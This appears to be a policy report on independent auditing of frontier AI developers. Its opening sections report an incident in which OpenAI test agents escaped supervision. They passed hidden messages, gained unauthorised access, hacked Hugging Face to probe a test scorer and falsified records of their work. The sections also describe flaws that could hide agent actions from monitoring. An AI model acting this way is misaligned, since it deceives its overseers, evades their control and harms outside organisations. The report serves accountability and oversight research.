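Before AI agents escaped supervision at OpenAI, outside assessors had warned that agents might do so. In February and March 2026 METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and had access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study as a pilot exercise. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

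In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's monitoring because the company had detected and shared several cases of bad behaviour, which suggested that it would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR cautioned that future models might learn to evade the monitoring, and that ordinary tests before release could not rule this out.

The monitoring was already falling short. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, the day METR published its report, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services. The security team rebuilt that service in early July after an outage, which also wiped the agents' messages. But the leaders handling the problem did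 not know how significant the messages were, and the company resumed its hacking tests.

By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI did its own investigation of the incident and also brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

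The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They already knew how to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated. Auditors rely heavily on such records, so they will need copies that the agents being tested cannot alter.

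The extra days on site improved the investigation. OpenAI supplied more complete records after the researchers pointed out gaps in the first set. The researchers had also mistaken the name of an agent for a stage in a group project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent that had helped to organise much of the work. They might have published that mistake if they had left after the two days originally planned.

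OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The company's investigation process and planned repairs were also out of scope. As a result, the researchers did not examine why the warning signs in May failed to reach the people who needed them in July. An auditor would want to examine this because other warnings may be lost in the same way. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled detection and response.

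Wijk and colleagues were unusually open in acknowledging that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh the effect of a critical report on future invitations.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It also said it was isolating its test environments more strictly and putting much more computing power into monitoring. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the outside assessors, because OpenAI was investigating the incident itself at the same time.

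METR has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood each had one other period of access to OpenAI that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher from each organisation examined the company's system for monitoring its agents. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and had to use OpenAI's devices.

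External evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also identified a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this.

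This is the clearest example so far of what access to a company's internal systems can add, since questioning the public model would not have exposed a gap in the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, published ten weeks after the work ended.

### When a test causes harm

The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, but outside auditors face the same danger. They measure hacking skill with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which is also the version most likely to do damage if it gets out.

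The attack was not an isolated case. Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents under test carried out a series of attacks on business and government websites in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Misconfigured tests involving Irregular, an outside contractor, have also caused harm, so hiring a specialist does not guarantee that a test is safe.

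These cases suggest several duties for auditors:

- **Try to break out before the model does.** OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service that they needed for installing software. An auditor should check every such connection and assume that the model will look for a way to misuse it.
- **Give the model a way to stop.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Auditors should remove impossible tasks where they can, and let the model give up on the rest.
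- **Watch the test while it runs.** Someone should have the authority to shut it down at once. OpenAI began stopping its tests only on 19 July, more than a week after the agents had started using Hugging Face credentials they had found online.
- **Warn the victims quickly.** The auditor and developer should agree in advance who will contact anyone the model harms. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.
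- **Decide who is responsible for the setup.** When a contractor runs a test on a developer's model, each may assume that the other has checked the internet connection. The contract should name the person who has to check it, and who pays if the check fails.

### How close did any of these come to a full audit?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a full audit in method. METR tested the company's claim against private evidence and published a conclusion. These reviews are best described as limited audits of a single argument. The work on GPT-5.6 Sol was an evaluation of one model, and the Hugging Face report was an incident investigation whose scope the developer had set. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies but only one kind of risk.

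None of these assessments checked a whole company's practices against outside standards. The developers also kept considerable control over what the public could read:

| Assessment | Developer's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text under a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR kept its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight |
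| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
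| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence |

The developers mostly used these powers sparingly, and METR says that reviews by OpenAI and Anthropic did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol or about sabotage. But readers know this only because METR disclosed it, and the rules for the pilot at OpenAI did not allow such disclosure.

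The pilot is also the closest thing to a first report by embedded evaluators. It ended before Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges in September, and McCandlish described METR's November assessment as separate from Anthropic's pledge. Full results from the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November are unlikely before spring 2027.

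## How are disputes over an audit decided?

The contract between a frontier AI developer and its auditor usually governs disputes between them, and there is no dedicated tribunal. The developer has the stronger position because it controls the evidence and often has a say over publication.

An audit can lead to several kinds of dispute. In the earlier example, an imaginary developer said its model "cannot give serious help with a cyberattack". The auditor may complain that it never received the logs it asked for. The developer may reply that the auditor tested an old version, or that the fault is real but minor. The auditor and developer may disagree about which passages of the report the public can read. Someone may claim that the auditor is unfit to do audits. If a regulator punishes the developer because of the report, the developer may challenge the regulator.

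Different kinds of dispute need different people to decide them. A judge can decide whether the law entitled the auditor to a log, but is a poor choice to decide whether a filter is strong enough.

| Dispute | Who decides now | Standard | Time limit | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer in practice; in Illinois from 2028, a court if the Attorney General sues | The contract; in Illinois, whether the material is "reasonably necessary" | None | The audit goes on without the evidence |
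| Facts | The auditor, after hearing the developer | The evidence | Set by contract, if at all | The report stays in draft |
| Seriousness of a finding | The auditor decides what to report; the developer decides how to respond | The audit criteria, or the auditor's own scale | None | The developer can release the model |
| Redaction | Usually the developer; in Illinois, a court if the Attorney General sues | In Illinois, whether the redaction is "necessary" for a permitted reason | Illinois requires publication within 30 days | The public reads the redacted copy |
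| Auditor's accreditation | The accrediting body, or California's Government Operations Agency for its register | The body's rules; in California, whether the auditor broke the law | California promises a "reasonable opportunity" to respond | The auditor stays on California's register |
| Regulator's decision | A court | Whether the decision was lawful and had enough evidence behind it | Two months to sue in the EU | An EU decision normally stays in force |

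### From comments on a draft to a second audit

The least burdensome procedure is for the developer to comment on the auditor's draft, as in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February 2026, and METR asked about more than two dozen points before sending back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March. METR updated the review and submitted it for Anthropic's publication check the next day. METR (2026) published both versions on 12 March, 29 days after the exchange began. The model was available to the public for most or all of that time.

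METR graded an objection as minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning that conclusion, and critical if it was likely to change the conclusion. It found no critical issues. After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It also downgraded an objection about whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking, because Anthropic had privately shared the results of further checks. Readers who compare the two versions of the review cannot check those private results.

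A company's comments on a draft can bias a report even if every correction is accurate, because the company has little reason to point out mistakes that make it look good. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for a similar problem. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. An auditor can reduce the bias from a company's comments by rechecking a random sample of its favourable findings as well as the findings the company disputes.

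If the auditor and developer still disagree, the auditor can keep its conclusion and record the developer's objection beside it. The two sides can also escalate the dispute to senior people who did not work on the audit, such as another partner at the audit firm and a board committee at the developer. Escalation is quick, but each of those people still belongs to one side.

In *mediation*, a neutral person helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. This works better for practical disputes, such as how an auditor can read sensitive logs without copying them, than for disputes about the auditor's conclusions, because an auditor should not bargain over what it believes.

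In *arbitration*, a neutral person makes a decision that both sides have agreed in advance to accept. Brundage and colleagues propose it for disagreements that ordinary review cannot resolve, if it does not significantly delay the audit. An arbitrator could decide whether the contract entitles the auditor to a document, or which version of the model the auditor had to test. But the arbitrator should not rewrite the auditor's opinion, because readers would no longer be getting the auditor's own judgment.

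Arbitration can be fairly fast. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator must normally issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. British construction law gives an adjudicator 28 days, and the losing side must comply at once even if it plans to challenge the decision in court. AI audits could also require immediate compliance, with a shorter deadline for the decision. But an arbitration between a developer and its auditor does not bind a regulator, and it may stay secret unless the contract provides for publication.

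A *second audit* is better for technical disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check audit quality by having a separate auditor repeat the work with the same access. The second auditor needs the original version of the model, the first auditor's methods and the unredacted evidence. The second auditor may need to repeat only the disputed test, which could take days instead of the months needed for a whole audit.

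A developer should not be able to keep commissioning audits until one comes out in its favour, so someone else should choose the second auditor. Both reports should go to everyone who received the first. If the auditors agree on the test results but disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, a third audit is unlikely to help, because the criteria are probably too vague. The body that wrote the criteria should clarify them.

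### When the developer refuses access

Financial auditors have detailed rules for a client that withholds evidence. Under the international standard ISA 705, the auditor first asks management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the company's board (or whoever else oversees management) and looks for another way to get the evidence. If it finds none, its response depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

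- If the possible effects are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*. This means that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of what the auditor could not check.
- If the effects could be material and widespread, the auditor resigns where it can. Otherwise it issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, a statement that it cannot reach a conclusion.

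The PCAOB's standard AS 3105 is stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally does not accept accounts with such a disclaimer from listed American companies.

An *adverse inference* goes further than a disclaimer, which only means "we don't know". It treats a company's refusal to provide material as evidence that the material would have hurt the company. American trade law allows the Commerce Department to choose among the available facts against a foreign exporter accused of dumping goods if the exporter does not cooperate to the best of its ability. American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. They may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive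 its opponent of them.

A developer's refusal to show its logs is stronger evidence of a problem when developers with clean logs rarely refuse. Suppose that one developer in five has a serious problem in its logs, and that 60% of those developers would refuse to show them. If half of the developers with clean logs would also refuse, to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a serious problem only from 20% to 23%. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the logs in a secure room at the developer's offices, and only 5% of developers with clean logs still refuse, while 60% of those with a serious problem still do. A refusal then raises the chance from 20% to 75%.

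When a developer refuses to give an auditor material, an adverse inference (presuming that the material would count against the developer) is fair only if the material is relevant, the developer controls it, and the auditor has offered a reasonably safe way to examine it. The developer should also have a chance to explain its refusal. Even then, the auditor should report the refusal and its effect on the audit, and leave a regulator or court to decide whether to draw that inference. Otherwise auditors could use the threat of a bad report to demand material they do not need.

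Neither Illinois nor California has adopted an adverse-inference rule for AI audits. The text of California's AB 1405 published by CalMatters does require auditors to disclose any material gaps in their evidence or access. The Illinois Act does not expressly require a list of what the developer withheld.

The Illinois Act also gives auditors no quick way to enforce their right of access. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the Act does not list refusal of access as a separate violation. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. That argument seems sound, but a court might take months to rule on it.

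### Disputes over redactions

The person who decides on a redaction has to weigh a secret against the public's need to understand the report. METR used four questions for the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Was the stated reason sound?
3. Did the redaction strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
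4. Did the missing information matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

METR considered all five redactions justified on balance, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm. It also reported that one redaction labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. These judgments help readers who cannot see the passages, but they were not binding, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR says it wants to limit such checks to redactions in future.

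In METR's study of AI agents at four companies, no company could veto the public report, but any of them could leave without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that foresaw an embarrassing dispute could have avoided it by leaving. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it argued over redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

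Brundage and colleagues propose sending redaction disputes to arbitration, or to a standards body once a suitable one exists. The arbitrator could read the disputed passage in private and rule within days. Under the Illinois Act, nobody automatically reviews the developer's redactions. If the developer removes too much, the Attorney General could sue it for failing to publish a compliant report, but may first have to work out what is missing using only a redacted copy.

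### Appeals by auditors

Losing accreditation can put an auditor out of business, so older systems let auditors contest the decision. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, distinguishes complaints from appeals. Anyone can complain about an accreditation body or an organisation it has accredited. An appeal is an organisation's request to reconsider a decision against it, and it must be handled by people who did not make that decision. ISO/IEC 17065 sets similar rules for certifiers, so a manufacturer that fails certification can appeal to people who did not work on its case. Both standards let each body set its own timetable.

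PCAOB discipline is closer to a trial. The staff bring charges and must show that the charges are more likely than not to be true. A hearing officer decides first, and the auditor can appeal to the Board. The auditor then has 30 days to ask the SEC to review the Board's decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court. Asking for SEC review automatically suspends the penalty unless the SEC orders otherwise.

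Delaying penalties until a case is decided protects auditors from losing their livelihoods over charges that later fail, but it also lets bad auditors keep working. The hearings are normally private, so clients and investors may not know about the charges. One small firm, Gately & Associates, issued 29 more audit reports between the start of its disciplinary case and the SEC's decision to uphold its expulsion.

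California has adopted a simpler version of these protections. An auditor facing removal from the register must get written reasons and a chance to respond, but the law sets no deadline and does not require a different official to hear the objection. The final text of SB 813 in GovBuddy does not mention appeals for IVOs. The agency could add an appeal to its procedures for ending a designation, and an auditor may be able to ask a state court to review the agency's decision.

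A good AI rule would allow a quick temporary suspension of an auditor when there is strong evidence of serious misconduct, followed by a full hearing within weeks. An auditor facing less serious charges could keep working while another auditor checks a sample of its reports.

### Challenging a regulator's decision

Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models procedural rights against the regulator, the European Commission, by applying the protections in an existing EU law on product safety. The Commission must give its exact reasons for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it and by when. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

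Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send its preliminary findings to the developer and give the developer a chance to respond. The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules that set out further safeguards. These rules should specify how a developer can see and challenge the evidence behind an evaluation, because a developer can do little to contest a result if it cannot find out how the evaluator ran the test.

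A developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The case may take years, and the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show that it has an arguable case and that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge weighs this against the public interest. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They are more reluctant to replace the Commission's view on a complex technical question, so a developer that thinks a test was flawed should contest it before the Commission decides.

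In Illinois, the Attorney General must sue and prove a violation before a developer owes a penalty for failing its audit duties or breaking its framework. The audit report is evidence, but the Act does not make the auditor's conclusion binding on the court. The developer can therefore dispute a finding in its defence, perhaps with a report from another expert. The Act provides for an administrative hearing only over a separate duty to file accurate company information with the state.

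Neither Illinois nor California provides a procedure for a developer to contest an auditor's finding before publication. The Illinois Act does not extend its 30-day publication deadline for disputes, so a developer at least cannot delay publication by contesting a finding.

### Adopt the recommendation or explain why not

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a company disagree with its auditor without first winning a dispute. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor adds recommendations and a timetable.

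The platform then has one month to adopt a report on what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must justify this and describe any alternative measures. It has to publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. Under the Illinois Act, developers have no duty to respond to an auditor's recommendations.

Platforms published their first DSA audits in late 2024. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, because one failed duty can be enough under the Commission's audit rules. The public could compare the auditor's criticism with the company's answer, which most AI assessments have not allowed. But there is little evidence so far that the auditors' recommendations changed how platforms behave.

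The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any of these audits existed. Strong enforcement still depended on the regulator's own investigation. The duty to explain is also weak, because a poor explanation has no immediate consequence unless the Commission decides to act on it.

A duty to adopt or explain would work well for slow-moving problems at AI developers, such as unclear responsibility for safety decisions, but a month is too long to wait when a model about to be released has a fault.

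### A dispute three weeks before release

Suppose the imaginary developer plans to release its model on Monday 27 March 2028. In its safety framework, the developer promises to release a model only if an auditor is 95% confident that fewer than 2% of attempts to get working attack code from the model will succeed.

On **6 March**, the auditor sends a draft report that calls the safeguard inadequate because attackers got working code in 12 of 200 attempts (6%).

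On 8 March, the developer objects that a search engine would have found five of the 12 pieces of code, and that the auditor tested the model before an important update to its filter.

On 10 March, the auditor replies that even without the five disputed cases, the attackers succeeded in seven of 200 attempts, or 3.5%. The first objection therefore cannot change the conclusion, and the auditor records it without investigating it. The second objection could change the conclusion, so the auditor confirms from the logs that the filter has changed and agrees to repeat the test.

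**16 March.** The new test is finished. Attackers succeeded in six of 400 attempts, or 1.5%. The developer says it has met the 2% limit. The auditor disagrees, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3%.

On 17 March, they ask an arbitrator to decide only whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. Both sides agree on the test results, so the arbitrator does not have to examine the model.

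On 22 March, the arbitrator sides with the auditor because the framework requires 95% confidence. If the framework had required only "a success rate below 2%", the developer would have had a good case.

**23 March.** The auditor issues its final report with the developer's objections attached.

The developer can strengthen the filter and delay the release, or release the model with its hacking-related features switched off. It could also release the model unchanged. Neither the auditor nor the arbitrator can stop that release unless the contract gives them the power to, though the Attorney General could later sue the developer for breaking its framework. If the audit report is the annual Illinois audit, the developer has until 22 April to publish it, so the public might not learn of the finding until 26 days after the release.

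Even this quick procedure used up most of the three weeks, and it worked only because the contract already named an arbitrator. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the exchange over corrections alone would have taken up to 21 days.

The contract should also settle what happens while a dispute is open. For a serious finding, the safest rule is to delay release of the disputed feature until the arbitrator decides. A mistaken hold costs the developer some revenue, but a mistaken release could help criminals, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Auditors make mistakes, so the hold should end after a short fixed period unless the arbitrator extends it. Minor findings should not delay a release.

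### Can outsiders contest a favourable report?

A developer gets several chances to challenge a critical report before anyone else reads it, while employees and members of the public have far fewer ways to challenge one that is too favorable.

In Illinois, an employee who learns that managers hid a failed test from the auditor may be able to report it to the Attorney General or the state's emergency management agency. From January 2027, the Act will protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken it. It will also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. Other employees may have protection under the state's general whistleblower law. But officials do not have to reopen the audit,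 and the Act does not require the auditor to correct its report.

From 2029, California's Government Operations Agency could receive misconduct reports about an auditor that ignored evidence or used unqualified staff. The agency could then remove the auditor from the register, but AB 1405 does not expressly allow it to withdraw or correct the auditor's favourable report.

In California, people harmed by a model can also challenge an audit in court. Under SB 813, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A victim could therefore argue that the auditor missed the fault, and use court procedures to seek unpublished documents. The Illinois Act does not give private individuals a right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. In the EU, companies that build products on a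 general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the AI Act, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report violations.

All of these routes are slow, and most outsiders will not know what the auditor overlooked. An oversight body could help by accepting confidential evidence from anyone and asking the auditor to respond within, say, ten days. If the evidence were credible and could change the audit's conclusion, the body could order a second auditor to repeat the relevant part of the work. It would need to reject weak complaints quickly, because competitors and campaigners could otherwise keep a sound audit in doubt indefinitely. Auditors can also commit to corrections. In its May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR promised to publish an update if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

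## What can be done when an audit finds a failing?

An auditor can report a failing but usually cannot make anyone fix it. In the example from March 2028, the auditor concluded that the imaginary developer's filter does not meet a limit in the company's own safety framework. What happens next depends on the developer, its customers and insurers, regulators and the courts.

The table lists the main remedies from mild to severe. Most are meant to prevent further harm, while fines mainly punish. People who want compensation usually have to sue the developer themselves.

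| Remedy | Who can impose it | What they must show | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan and re-test | Developer and auditor, by agreement; the European Commission can make a developer's promises binding | A specific fault | Prevents harm |
| Published adverse finding | Auditor or developer; Illinois will require developers to publish from 2028 | The auditor's evidence | Prevents harm by warning customers |
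| Downgraded or withdrawn certificate | The body that issued it | The company no longer meets the standard | Prevents harm by warning customers |
| Lost insurance or public contracts | Insurers and government buyers | Whatever the policy, contract or purchasing rules require | Protects the insurer or buyer |
| Court-supervised monitor | A judge, often as part of a settlement | A violation, unless the company agrees | Prevents harm |
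| Fine | A court in Illinois, California or New York; the European Commission | A violation of the law | Punishes |
| Injunction (a court order to do or stop something) | A court | An unlawful practice or a danger to the public | Prevents harm |
| Limits on release | The European Commission | The limit is "necessary and appropriate" | Prevents harm |
| Model withdrawal | The European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Prevents harm |

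### Remedies that need no court

In a correction plan, the developer sets out what it will change and by when. The imaginary developer might promise a second filter by 10 April. The auditor would then repeat the test with fresh attacks, because a filter that blocks only the old ones could otherwise pass without making the system any safer. In the last test, six of 400 attempts succeeded. In another 400, the filter could let through at most three and still meet the framework's limit with 95% confidence.

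Asking the developer to fix the fault is often the best remedy because it is quick, but it relies on the developer's cooperation. An early version of California's SB 813, described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have added some public pressure by requiring private certifiers to report each year which repairs they had prescribed and whether developers had made them. The enacted law does not require these reports.

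Publishing a finding hurts the developer only if readers can act on it. A hospital that learns its AI model has a weak filter can demand a better filter or change supplier. But customers can't put this pressure on a developer over a model it uses only internally.

The early version of SB 813 would also have required certifiers to withdraw certification from any model that stopped meeting their requirements, and the developer would then have lost some protection in lawsuits. The enacted law does not create certificates for models. A company can still lose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how it manages its AI work, but this would mostly damage its reputation.

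An insurer that reads a bad audit can raise the premium, exclude the risk or refuse to renew the policy. This puts little pressure on a developer with enough cash to go without insurance, unless the law or its customers require cover. Insurers also care mainly about losses they would have to pay for. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one.

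Government buyers can switch to another supplier. U.S. federal agencies can also bar a company from new contracts, normally for up to three years. Federal rules allow this only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so fixing the failing promptly counts in the company's favour. An agency that depends on one of the few frontier developers may hesitate to use this power.

### What the state laws punish

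In Illinois, a court will be able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The Illinois General Assembly listed the violations that can lead to these fines:

- failing to publish or send a document that the Act requires, or producing one that falls short
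- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's framework
- failing to have an independent audit
- failing to report a serious safety incident
- breaking the company's own framework

Illinois also has a smaller penalty for failing to file a company statement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of who owns the company and whom officials can contact. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

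California and New York have similar limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature originally voted for $10 million and $30 million. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, the only one of the three laws already in force.

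### Is a bad audit itself a violation?

In Illinois, an audit report that finds a failing is only evidence for the Attorney General to use in court. A developer that hires a qualified auditor and publishes the report on time has met its audit duty, even if the report is damning. If the auditor's tests showed that a filter didn't work and the developer released its model without fixing it, the test results should make it fairly easy to prove that the developer broke its framework.

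Some adverse findings might not lead to a fine. The auditor checks whether the company has reviewed its framework at least once a year, but failing to do so is not on the list of punishable violations. If an auditor reported that a company had not reviewed its framework for two years, the Attorney General might be unable to seek a penalty unless the framework itself promised a review.

There are good reasons to treat an audit only as evidence. Auditors are private organisations and can make mistakes, so a developer should get a hearing before it pays a fine. If an unfavourable report automatically led to a fine, some auditors would also soften their reports, because a single harsh finding could cost their client millions.

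This process is slow because the Attorney General has to start from a redacted report and prove again what the auditor found. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by giving developers a deadline, such as 30 days, to repair a serious fault and pass a re-test. The violation would then be missing the deadline, and a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a weak safeguard. The developer would still need a quick way to contest the original finding.

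### California's case against OpenAI

States can also use laws that were not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

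The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the defendants would owe a total of $400,000. But courts can also count each deceptive communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court did so and left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

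The court order would probably matter more than the fine. According to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026), it would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If OpenAI only had to pay a fine, it could decide that paying was cheaper than changing how it runs its tests.

A judge cannot easily check whether a test environment is secure, so such an order may need a monitor, an outside expert who watches the company and reports to the court. The monitor also needs to be independent of the company. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's controls were working effectively. A year later, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data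 on tens of millions of users.

In his complaint, Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's October finding that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might now advise other developers to publish less. But secrecy also carries legal risk, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

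Florida's Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June under similar general laws, over harm from ChatGPT. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could influence a manager who is not much concerned about a fine paid by shareholders.

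### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission can fine developers and restrict their models without going to court first. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If an outside evaluator found a serious fault, the Commission could act in several steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and other information.
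2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. It can discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding.
4. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can tell the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

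The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds for a fine are breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure under Article 93. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million.

Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while a recall also reaches copies already in use. Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a clearer test for requiring a developer to reduce a risk, even though that is a milder measure than either. The Commission can require it only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Under the article, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong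 evidence for them.

These powers have gaps. A recall cannot retrieve every copy of an open-weight model, and developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Article 93 mainly concerns models on the market, so it may not cover one that a developer is still testing. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Cutting off computing power might stop such a model, but it creates other problems.

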